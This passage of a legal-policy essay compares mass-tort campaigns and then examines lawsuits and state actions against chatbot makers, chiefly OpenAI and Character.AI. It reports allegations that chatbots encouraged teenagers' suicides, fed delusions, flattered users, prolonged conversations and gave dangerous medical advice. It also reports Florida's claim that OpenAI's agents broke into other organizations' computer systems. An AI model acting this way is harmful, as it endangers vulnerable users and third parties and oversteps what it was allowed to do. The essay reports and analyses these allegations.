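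None of this explains why opioid companies paid almost two hundred times as much as paint makers. The number of governments suing helps explain it, since more than 3,000 sued over opioids and ten were involved in California's lead paint case.

### Why pooling matters

In this invented example, an injured person has a 10% chance of winning $3 million, and proving the case at trial would cost $1 million. Most of that money would go on evidence about the product, which would be the same for every plaintiff. If 2,000 people with identical claims shared $50 million of this common evidence, each person's share would be $25,000.

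| | One claim alone | 2,000 claims together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 10% | 10% each |
| Award for a win | $3 million | $3 million each |
| Expected value | $300,000 | $600 million |
| Cost of proof | $1 million | $50 million |
| Expected result after costs | Loss of $700,000 | Gain of $550 million |

Grouping the claims doesn't improve the evidence or the odds, but it brings the cost of the common proof down to $25,000 per claim, so a claim that no sensible lawyer would take alone becomes part of a very valuable group.

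Lawyers need more claims than their clients do to break even. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings can expect $100,000 from each claim, so it takes 500 claims to cover the $50 million. Individual proof can also make the case unprofitable. If each of the 2,000 plaintiffs needs another $100,000 of medical evidence, total costs rise to $250 million while the lawyers' expected share stays at $200 million. Pooling is profitable for lawyers only if the questions that differ from person to person are cheap to answer, or if the defendant settles before anyone has to answer them.

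The company's risk also depends on how closely the claims are linked. If the 2,000 results are independent, it will lose about 200 cases and pay close to $600 million. If every claim instead depends on one disputed point of law, which plaintiffs have a 10% chance of winning, the company has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying $6 billion. The average is still $600 million, but a company that $6 billion would bankrupt might pay more than the average to avoid that risk. Real campaigns fall in between because the plaintiffs share some legal and scientific questions but not others.

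A company can respond by making each claim more expensive. Purdue reportedly spent about $400 million fighting OxyContin suits between 2001 and 2006, according to Engstrom and Rabin. That is around $80,000 for each of the roughly 5,000 plaintiffs they count in the first wave, more than five times the average Purdue paid patients in the 2007 settlement. This strategy works when plaintiffs sue one at a time, but it is much less useful against thousands of governments that share lawyers, experts and a federal database.

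Settling with everyone who has sued doesn't remove the risk either. Engstrom and Rabin report that the governments and hospitals suing over opioids were only about 10% of those that could have sued. An opioid company could have paid all of them and then faced nine times as many new plaintiffs.

### Asbestos, PFAS, vaping and fast food

Four campaigns outside the table make a rough test of these conclusions.

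Asbestos shows that plaintiffs can win without concentrated defendants. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims, more than 8,000 companies had been sued and about $70 billion had been spent on the litigation, according to Rand Corporation researchers. Most of the victims were workers who had breathed the dust on the job, so the companies had trouble blaming them. Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that rarely has any other cause, so the medical link was much easier to prove than a link between smoking and one person's heart attack. Dozens of the companies went bankrupt, and later claimants often had to accept a fraction of what they were owed.

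PFAS are long-lasting industrial chemicals that 3M and other companies made for products such as firefighting foam and stain-resistant fabrics. Some are linked to cancer and liver damage. In November 2026, 3M agreed, without admitting liability, to pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years to people who say the chemicals made them ill. The company expects the deal to cover 115,000 to 120,000 claimants, including firefighters and military personnel, according to MPR News' *3M to pay $7 billion to settle ‘forever chemicals’ firefighting foam claims* (2026).

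That is a little over $60,000 each before legal fees, or under $60,000 if a $680 million reserve for future claims comes out of the same money. Very few of these people could have afforded a trial to win that much. 3M can cancel the deal if too few of them sign up (Boone, 2026, *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion*), so it is paying to end the litigation, as the opioid companies were.

PFAS injuries are hard to trace to a particular product because the diseases have other causes and chemicals from different products can mix in the same groundwater. Judge Richard Gergel, who runs the federal proceeding, decided to limit the first injury trial to kidney cancer so that jurors could study one disease properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *First US Trial Over PFAS Injuries to Focus on Kidney Cancer* (2025). In other respects, the plaintiffs were in a strong position. They had done nothing wrong,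 and the suits commonly alleged that 3M had known of the risks for years without fully disclosing them to regulators. The Star Tribune's *3M makes $10.5B settlement in 'forever chemical' cases involving drinking water* notes that 3M maintains the chemicals are safe at the levels found in the environment.

Water suppliers had settled with 3M first. 3M (2023) put the present value of that deal's future payments at up to $10.3 billion, and later listed payments that could total $12.5 billion by 2036. The two campaigns that paid individuals well, asbestos and PFAS, both had very large numbers of claimants who were hard to blame. So a government plaintiff isn't essential if enough injured people look innocent.

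The vaping lawsuits had nearly every feature of the successful cases. Juul sold a branded product, dominated the American market and attracted teenagers, and states sued over its marketing to them. It agreed to pay about $438 million to 34 states and territories in 2022 and $462 million to another six states and Washington, D.C., in 2023. These settlements fit the pattern, but they would also fit almost any other theory.

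The fast-food case is more informative because it had several of the same features and still failed. In August 2002 a group of New York children sued McDonald's, claiming that misleading advertising had led them to eat food that made them obese and ill. The case had one rich defendant, and nobody had committed a crime. A judge threw out the claims twice in 2003, but an appeals court revived three of them in 2005 because New York's consumer-protection law doesn't require proof that buyers relied on a particular statement.

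Pogue (2010), in *Pelman v. McDonald's Corp*, then refused to let the children sue on behalf of other New York consumers. The court would have had to examine separately whether and how the advertising had injured each child, and those inquiries would have outweighed the questions the children had in common. More than eight years after the suit began, the plaintiffs still could not pool their claims (the left-hand column of the pooling table). Consumer-protection law is much more useful to attorneys general seeking penalties than it was to these children, who wanted compensation for illness.

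### Politics, lawyers' money and timing

Kendrick instead emphasizes failures of regulation, and expects governments to turn to public nuisance whenever regulators and legislators seem to have left a disaster unaddressed. Opioids fit this account. Engstrom and Rabin report that the Drug Enforcement Administration allowed a dramatic increase in oxycodone production between 2003 and 2013, while its own shipment data showed the scale of the problem. But cities also complained of weak regulation when they sued over guns, lead paint and carbon emissions, so regulatory failure explains why governments sue better than it explains why they recover money.

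The amount of money recovered tracks political agreement more closely than it tracks any of the seven features. All fifty states settled with the cigarette makers and all fifty sued over opioids, which Kendrick finds striking in such a divided period. Forty-nine states joined the mortgage settlement and 47 joined the Meta settlement. Each of those campaigns produced at least $17 billion. Few states joined the suits over handguns, lead paint or climate change, and Congress protected the gun industry.

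Causation could easily run the other way, because attorneys general have every reason to join a case once a payout looks likely. Most states sued the cigarette makers only after others had begun to do well against them. Still, a large bipartisan group of states makes it harder for an industry to get an immunity law through Congress, and that alone could help plaintiffs a lot.

The Chamber's institute puts more weight on lawyers and investors. It describes firms recruiting cities as clients, advertising to shape public opinion, and then using the number of claims to force a settlement. Outside investors supply some of the money, regularly providing more than $50 million to a single firm. The incentives are large. By the institute's account, Motley Rice, a firm whose lawyers had worked on the tobacco suits, received $396 million in fees from the opioid settlements. The firm also helped negotiate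 3M's injury deal.

The institute's figures fit the pooling argument. It counts more than 3,000 state and local governments in the opioid litigation and only a little over 60 cities and counties in the climate suits. It says the climate suits have not won a single nuisance claim. But lawyers and investors choose campaigns they expect to win. In June 2025 plaintiffs added more than 700 cases to the federal PFAS proceeding, and one plaintiffs' firm said lawyers were hurrying to file before a possible settlement. So some of the claims that seem to have forced a settlement were filed because lawyers already expected one.

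Timing matters too, because later campaigns build on earlier ones. Engstrom and Rabin caution against treating every unpaid plaintiff as a failure, since the early smokers who lost or gave up left behind documents, publicity and some useful precedents. Rose Cipollone's family collected nothing, but the FDA later relied on a document from their case. Lawyers who had sued the cigarette makers went on to lead the opioid suits. The seven campaigns are therefore not independent, and the social media suits might have gone very differently if they had come before tobacco.

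### What seven campaigns can't prove

Seven features that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, but there are only seven campaigns, and any campaign could be unusual for a reason that isn't on the list. Comparing lawsuits within a campaign is more reliable because fewer things differ between them. For example, smokers' lawsuits can be compared with the states', Rhode Island's with California's, and Mexico's with the Sandy Hook families'.

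Hindsight also affects the ratings, since documents that seem damning after a company has paid billions might have seemed ambiguous if it had won. The choice of campaigns is biased by outcomes too, because a campaign that collapsed after two early dismissals is unlikely to become a well-known example.

Many of the features also occur together. A company that hides a danger tends to leave documents about it, and a suit by a state often comes with better-funded lawyers and many other suits. The tobacco suits can therefore suggest that the change of plaintiff mattered most, but we can't use them to measure how much it mattered.

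The cases that reach judgment are a problem of their own. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that they are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes. In their model, two sides go to trial only if they disagree enough about the likely result. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give the condition as

P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

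where P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, C is what a trial costs both sides, S is what settling costs them and J is the award. If $3 million is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $600,000 more than a settlement, they go to trial only when their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Large disagreements are most likely in close cases. Klerman and Lee give an example in which both sides misjudge the facts slightly. If the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly on the borderline, a modest difference of opinion can lead the two sides to put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%, and the case goes to trial. If the plaintiff's case looks hopeless from the start, the same difference of opinion produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, which leaves little to dispute. Trials therefore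 include a disproportionate share of close cases.

Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials when both sides have the same amount at stake. That prediction has had only modest support, partly because they assumed that nearly every case settles, while in America the share is closer to two-thirds. Their basic point, that cases reaching trial aren't representative of all disputes, has held up much better. In a study of medical malpractice, 10% of claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. Doctors and their insurers had settled most of the strong claims, so trials alone made patients' complaints look weaker than they were.

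Selection doesn't always work in that direction. Klerman found that juries in some thirteenth-century English criminal cases convicted 82% of defendants whose cases went ahead normally, but only 37% of those who had tried to settle. A study of New York City injury suits found almost no difference between settled and tried cases.

The model also assumes that a settlement ends the matter. Cigarette makers didn't believe that, and refused to settle with any smoker. The smokers who reached trial were those who could afford to continue. This is a different kind of selection from the model's, and the trial results are little help in estimating how many smokers had good cases.

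Klerman and Lee argue that win rates can reveal something about the law. Selection effects are usually only partial, so comparisons over time or between courts can be useful if the mix of cases is similar. Similarity is harder to assume on appeal, because a company that expects to lose can settle after the trial, as Teva and Walgreens did over opioids. The companies that kept litigating in Oklahoma, Ohio and Maryland won in the states' highest courts, but they may have kept litigating because the law there looked more favorable.

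## Can people harmed by chatbots win in court?

A family suing over a chatbot often starts with a saved conversation in which one company's product addresses one person. Smokers, many opioid patients and lead-poisoned children had no such record. Users and their families accuse chatbot makers of contributing to suicides, feeding delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The first prominent case ended in a settlement. The largest group of cases, against ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, had not reached trial by the start of December 2026.

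### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking with AI-generated characters, had pushed him to kill himself. The defendants were the app's maker, its founders and Google, which had invested in it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed, including the claims for wrongful death and for breach of Florida's consumer-protection law, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling established only that such a suit could go ahead. Lawyers paid attention to it because Conway did not accept Character.AI's arguments that its app was a service rather than a product and that its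 output was protected speech.

The two sides announced in January 2026 that they would settle, as *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* also reports. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them.

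Their *First Amended Complaint* contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, over a defective design and missing warnings, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The other three are a claim under California's unfair-competition law, a wrongful-death claim, and a survival action, which lets an estate bring the claims the dead person could have brought.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also say OpenAI has technology for blocking users who ask for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If they can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

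In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading" of his chats showed the chatbot hadn't caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company also said Raine had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

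On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy then grouped the case with 11 others under California's version of multidistrict litigation (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, which halted arguments over whether the complaints were legally valid. The Raines had sued months before most of the others, so sharing the work would help them less and the delay would hurt them more.

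### The suits pending in late 2026

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the group of cases against OpenAI, which had grown from 12 to 33 by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. No trial had been held by December 1, so the first is very unlikely to come before 2027.

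OpenAI faced 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14 alone, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list them. Eight came from state attorneys general, four from individuals or their families, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. The private suits that users and families filed against OpenAI in 2026 include the following allegations:

- **Suicide.** Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026 after conversations in which, his father says, ChatGPT persuaded him that a person of good character was bound to suffer. In June a mother sued over her daughter's suicide, as CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported.
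- **Delusion.** Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, says that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left Mariah Hill and Garrett Works with psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. A man with bipolar disorder says the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
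- **Medical advice.** The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor says its advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

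The plaintiffs' lawyers have relevant experience. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center jointly brought Garcia's case, and by late 2025 they were representing five other families against Character.AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center was founded to sue social media companies, and the chatbot suits also blame the product's design. The lawyers' request to group the OpenAI cases lists design features such as a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user, constant prompting to continue the conversation, and round-the-clock availability.

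With only 33 suits in the group, it is too early to compare them with the tobacco, asbestos and opioid litigation, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) does. The $50 million of common evidence in the earlier pooling example would cost about $1.5 million per claim if split among 33 claims, five times the average value of a claim in that example. The lawyers will have to spend much less, bring in many more clients or win much larger awards.

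OpenAI may not be able to keep every case in the group. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of a ChatGPT user continue a separate federal suit, even though a related state case made the same claims. Courthouse News reports that Seeborg accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law.

### What a chat log proves

A chat log shows which product a plaintiff used and who made it, which the lead paint plaintiffs never managed to show. It often shows the version too. Tech Justice Law says the grouped cases focus on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so evidence about how OpenAI tested and released that model could help many plaintiffs.

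The log can also show what the user had told the product. Cigarette makers never had nearly that much information about one smoker. According to the Habib complaint, Mathias asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself, and in April asked it to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, which it did. If those messages are in the record, OpenAI can't claim the conversation gave no sign of danger.

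Cause is much harder to prove from a chat log. Mathias's father told KQED that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia," the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). A jury can see from the count what the conversations were about, but to prove that they caused his death, the family has to show that he would probably have lived without them. Most of what bears on that is missing from the log, including his conversations with other people and anything he thought but never typed.

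The order of events can help either side. The Habib complaint says ChatGPT introduced the dark ideas unprompted, and if the chat log confirms this, the family has good evidence that the boy didn't bring them to the conversation. In the Raine case, OpenAI uses the order against the parents, because Adam described having suicidal thoughts before his first chat.

Both sides in the Raine case may be quoting the same log accurately, since ChatGPT could have referred Raine to help 100 times and also discouraged him from talking to his parents. His parents can also use the referrals to argue that the system detected the danger 100 times and still continued the conversation. Jurors will probably care more about what ChatGPT wrote in his last days than about either side's total.

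Causation is simpler to trace in medical cases. If a chat log contains a dosing schedule, blood tests or leftover pills may show whether the patient followed it, and a neurologist can testify about the effect of stopping the drug. The pastor's case is harder because he must show that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism.

The logs can also embarrass the plaintiff. Cigarette companies had to question a smoker's neighbors and former spouses to find damaging personal details, but a chatbot company may already have years of a user's confessions. OpenAI (2025) filed Raine's transcripts under seal and says the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. Families who want to show jurors the worst messages may have to show them the rest of the logs too.

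### Suicide, prior illness and the terms of use

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the legal connection between someone else's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions when, for instance, the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does, or caused the mental state that led to it. OpenAI can argue that it runs a general-purpose tool and owes its users no such duty.

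The October suits accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, which is a crime in California. Plaintiffs may struggle to prove intent. A program has none in the legal sense, so they would have to connect the encouragement to decisions by people at the company. The negligence argument looks stronger. OpenAI built safeguards for suicidal users, so it can hardly argue that a suicide was unforeseeable. Opioid wholesalers had a similar problem when they blamed crooked pharmacies that they had a duty to watch for.

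A jury can still assign part of the blame to the person who died. In California that reduces the award, whereas New Jersey's rule eliminated it for Rose Cipollone's estate.

OpenAI's defense relies most on Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, and the man with bipolar disorder will face the same defense. Plaintiffs can partly answer it with the rule about fragile victims that the New Mexico judge applied to Meta, but only after they prove that the chatbot did some harm. They can also argue that a flattering, always-available chatbot is especially dangerous to vulnerable people. The Habibs avoid much of this problem because Tech Justice Law says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause.

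OpenAI has also argued in court that Raine broke its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. This is probably its weakest defense. Minors can usually get out of contracts they sign, and the attorneys general point out that the company gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. A rule against suicidal conversations also gives OpenAI little protection when ChatGPT continues them.

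### Is a chatbot a product?

In a strict liability claim, a family can focus on whether the design was defective and mostly avoid arguing about how careful the company was. But strict liability covers products, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service.

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that Conway treated Character.AI as a product because Garcia blamed the app's design for the harm. Conway's reasoning covers the way the app works but not the ideas its characters express. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues for extending product liability to social media. It notes that the American Law Institute's restatement leaves room to treat software as a product when people get and use it much as they do physical goods. A service usually involves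 a direct relationship with a particular customer, whereas a platform company supplies the same thing to billions of people.

Chatbots fit that distinction less neatly than Instagram does. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, which makes it look mass-produced, but it writes a different answer for each of them. The argument for treating it as a product is still stronger, because nobody at OpenAI decides what to tell a particular user, and any defect would be in something every user receives.

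If the families lose this point, they can still sue for negligence. The Raines have pleaded both, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta liable for negligence.

### Whose words are they?

Character.AI's lawyers argued that awarding damages would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech, and that "the First Amendment bars such attempted regulation via tort law." Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" that the app's output is speech, according to the Daily Journal. She said the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind these chatbots) should count as speech. Futurism interprets her ruling as making intent the test.

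Her ruling leaves the question open. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports that she rejected the companies' free-speech defense "at least for now." A test based on intent also has a weakness, since readers may have a right to receive a text whatever produced it. A law against chatbots criticizing the president would surely raise a free-speech problem even if no human wrote the criticism.

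But a free speech defense is unlikely to defeat every claim. Companies can be liable for dangerous instructions and false safety claims, and features such as stored memories aren't messages. A tapering schedule for epilepsy medication is far from the kind of speech the First Amendment mainly protects. The Habib suit is more vulnerable to this defense because much of it concerns conversations about Stoic philosophy, although the alleged failure to respond to a suicidal child doesn't depend on those ideas.

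Section 230 protects chatbot makers much less than it protects Meta, because it covers only content that others supply, and the company's own model writes a chatbot's answers. Semafor quotes Altman telling the Senate in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," and notes that Conway didn't directly address the issue. A company could still argue that an answer repeats a website, or that the user supplied the harmful idea. Those arguments are plausible when a chatbot quotes search results but weak when it writes advice for one person.

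The two defenses also undermine each other. If a company argues that a chatbot's answers are the company's own protected speech, it will find it harder to argue that they are someone else's content.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

Jurors may decide that the AI was at fault, but an AI can't be sued or pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short stories about accidental harm. The stories involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

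Participants first divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that ran the AI (the deployer), the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last stage, participants learned how their percentages would affect the money.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI in at least one. In 71 of the 97 judgments analyzed that blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both instead of the deployer. This figure overstates the shift because it includes any juror who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for this, the researchers found that blame moved disproportionately to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

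Three participants started with identical answers about the leaked manuscript and then diverged:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In most chatbot injury suits the user is also the victim, so any blame shifted to the user would reduce the award. If these percentages applied to such a case, the plaintiff would collect $55,000 of a $100,000 loss under the first division and $30,000 under the third. In a state that bars recovery by plaintiffs who are more than half at fault, the plaintiff would collect nothing under the second or third division.

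The weight-loss story is the closest to the medical suits. A man asks an AI for a diet plan and gives it to a friend with kidney problems, who ignores its advice to see a doctor. The researchers wrote the story to suggest that the victim was about 50% at fault, and participants put the figure at 64% on average once the AI was excluded. A warning to see a doctor may therefore be a powerful defense, although the researchers deliberately wrote the story so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm.

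Participants rarely changed their findings to influence the payout. Under rules with a sharp cutoff, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it in the last stage, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The researchers conclude that lawmakers could let victims collect the full award from any careless deployer or user without tempting jurors to invent fault. Such a rule wouldn't help a plaintiff who was also the user.

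The study is a limited guide to the chatbot trials. None of the stories involves suicide, a child or emotional dependence, and the participants read a paragraph alone instead of hearing weeks of testimony and deliberating with others. Everyone also started with the option of blaming the AI, so the study can't show whether jurors who never had it would divide the fault differently.

### Rating the chatbot suits

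Private chatbot suits score five and a half out of seven on the scale used for the seven earlier campaigns. Opioids, social media, lead paint and climate change got the same score, so the individual ratings are more informative than the total. A case like the Habibs', involving a child with no known illness and an explicit chat log, has a good chance of producing a settlement, as Garcia's did. An adult with a long illness and a chat log full of referrals to help has a much weaker claim.

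| Feature | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Yes | The log identifies the product and the company, though not the cause of the harm |
| No intervening wrongdoer | Yes | No criminal stands between the chatbot and the user; suicide counts under the victim's own conduct |
| Few defendants, able to pay | Yes | ChatGPT dominates, and its maker is a large company |
| Internal documents | Partly | Whistleblowers have come forward, but the pause delayed the fight over evidence |
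| Blameless victim or surrogate plaintiff | Partly | Strong for children with no earlier symptoms, weaker for adults who were already ill or ignored warnings |
| Deception or rule-breaking | Partly | Plaintiffs allege false claims of safety, but no court has ruled on them |
| No immunity | Yes | No statute bars the suits, Section 230 probably doesn't apply, and the free-speech defense is unresolved |

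## Can states sue AI companies as they sued tobacco companies?

A state can sue an AI company over what it told the public without having to show what a chatbot did to a particular person, as a family suing over ChatGPT must. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026, in a circuit court in Highlands County. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. A private plaintiffs' firm, Keller Postman, is working alongside the state's lawyers, as outside firms did in the tobacco suits.

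### Ten claims

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, all under state law:

- four under the state's consumer-protection statute, for unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent;
- negligence and gross negligence;
- strict product liability for a defective design and for missing warnings;
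- fraudulent misrepresentation, the only claim that leaves Altman out;
- public nuisance.

Florida describes a wide range of harms, including Adam Raine's suicide and the death of a Texas teenager after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug. It also describes the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025 after asking ChatGPT how his Glock worked. Other passages concern bad tax advice, lawyers fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and studies linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness and weaker reasoning.

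Florida links these harms through OpenAI's marketing, contrasting them with a company post claiming that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and with Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." The range of harms suits a nuisance claim, which requires an injury to the whole community, but it makes causation harder to prove, because a suicide, a shooting and a wrong tax return each need separate evidence.

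The case against Altman is strongest on the release of GPT-4o in 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If that is true, Altman made the decision that Florida calls reckless. But about 30 paragraphs of the complaint concern his career and honesty with colleagues, going back to a phone-location startup sold in 2012. They make Altman look bad without showing that anyone in Florida was deceived, and a judge could keep many of them from the jury. OpenAI is worth more than $850 billion by Florida's figure, so the state doesn't need Altman's money, and suing him mainly adds pressure to settle.

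The nuisance claim avoids a weakness that helped defeat Rhode Island's suit against paint makers, which no longer controlled the paint on other people's walls. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls and can change it for every user at once, so a court could order it to end the problem. But Florida's precedents are discouraging. In 2001 a state appeals court threw out Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers, seeing the suit as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts.

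### State or federal court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, citing Florida's claim about children's data, which relies on a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Florida had tried to prevent this by stating that it was making no federal claims. It says collecting the data broke the state's own law, which treats breaches of certain other consumer-protection rules as violations. OpenAI replied that the claim still depended on federal law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida called the move "frivolous" and an attempt to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

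Florida wants a local jury and state judges, who can develop state law more freely. Federal judges usually hesitate to extend it. New Mexico kept its case against Meta in state court and won there. Moving to federal court gives OpenAI judges who are more cautious about untested legal theories and, at the least, some delay.

The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. By early September she had sent it back to state court, holding that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). She also rejected the argument that federal law had taken over the subject so completely that the state claims were really federal ones. Moving to federal court and back took about ten weeks, compared with five years in Boulder's climate case. Companies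 usually can't appeal this kind of order, but the oil companies in Boulder's case could because they had also claimed to be acting under federal officers, and the law makes an exception for that claim.

### The request to halt new models

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what Florida wants. OpenAI would have to:

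- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent;
- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The motion also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language.

Florida supported its first demand with new evidence. It cited several incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into or attacked other organizations' computer systems, a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and OpenAI's public statements in favor of slowing down. The state's lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast," and Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. As far as news coverage shows, the judge had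 not ruled by early December 2026.

The demand to halt development is the weakest part of the motion. A temporary injunction normally preserves the situation while a court decides the claims already before it. The June claims are about a chatbot and how OpenAI advertised it, and they don't mention agents breaking into computers. The closest claim, Florida's allegation that OpenAI releases products without adequate testing, might support an order about releases but probably not one about research in California. OpenAI can also argue that a company may favor limits on the whole industry without agreeing to be the only one that stops. The New Mexico judge reasoned similarly when he let Meta keep endless scrolling.

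The narrower demands have a better chance because a judge can order a company to get parental consent or stop making a false claim without deciding how AI research should proceed. An order barring ChatGPT from using first-person language would be harder to defend, since it would dictate the chatbot's wording and raise the free-speech question that *Garcia* left open.

### What other states have done

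Florida's suit is part of a wider, bipartisan effort that has also touched Anthropic and the makers of systems like Google's Gemini, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). The main actions over chatbots include:

- **August 2025:** Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio for possibly deceptive marketing of chatbots as mental-health tools.
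- **January 2026:** Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer-protection law over harm to children.
- **Spring 2026:** Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read the Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. It was still under way when the state filed its civil suit, according to the Florida Attorney General.
- **October 2026:** State attorneys general filed eight complaints against OpenAI in two days.

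That is far fewer than the 47 states that settled with Meta, but the tobacco campaign also began with one state, and most others joined within about three years.

### What a state gains

A state that sues for deception doesn't have to defend the victim's choices. This helped the states succeed against cigarette makers after smokers' own lawsuits had failed. OpenAI's point that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT is no defense to a claim that the company falsely told parents its product was safe. Florida gives up some of this advantage by also suing for negligence and product liability. Those claims seek damages for injuries to the state "and its citizens", so OpenAI can ask which citizens were injured, how ChatGPT injured them and why they aren't suing for themselves.

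The penalties could be enormous. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as one violation. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, tens of thousands of them under 13. The table uses low figures from those ranges and an invented number of advertisements.

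| One violation for each | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advertisement | 100 | $1 million |
| User under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
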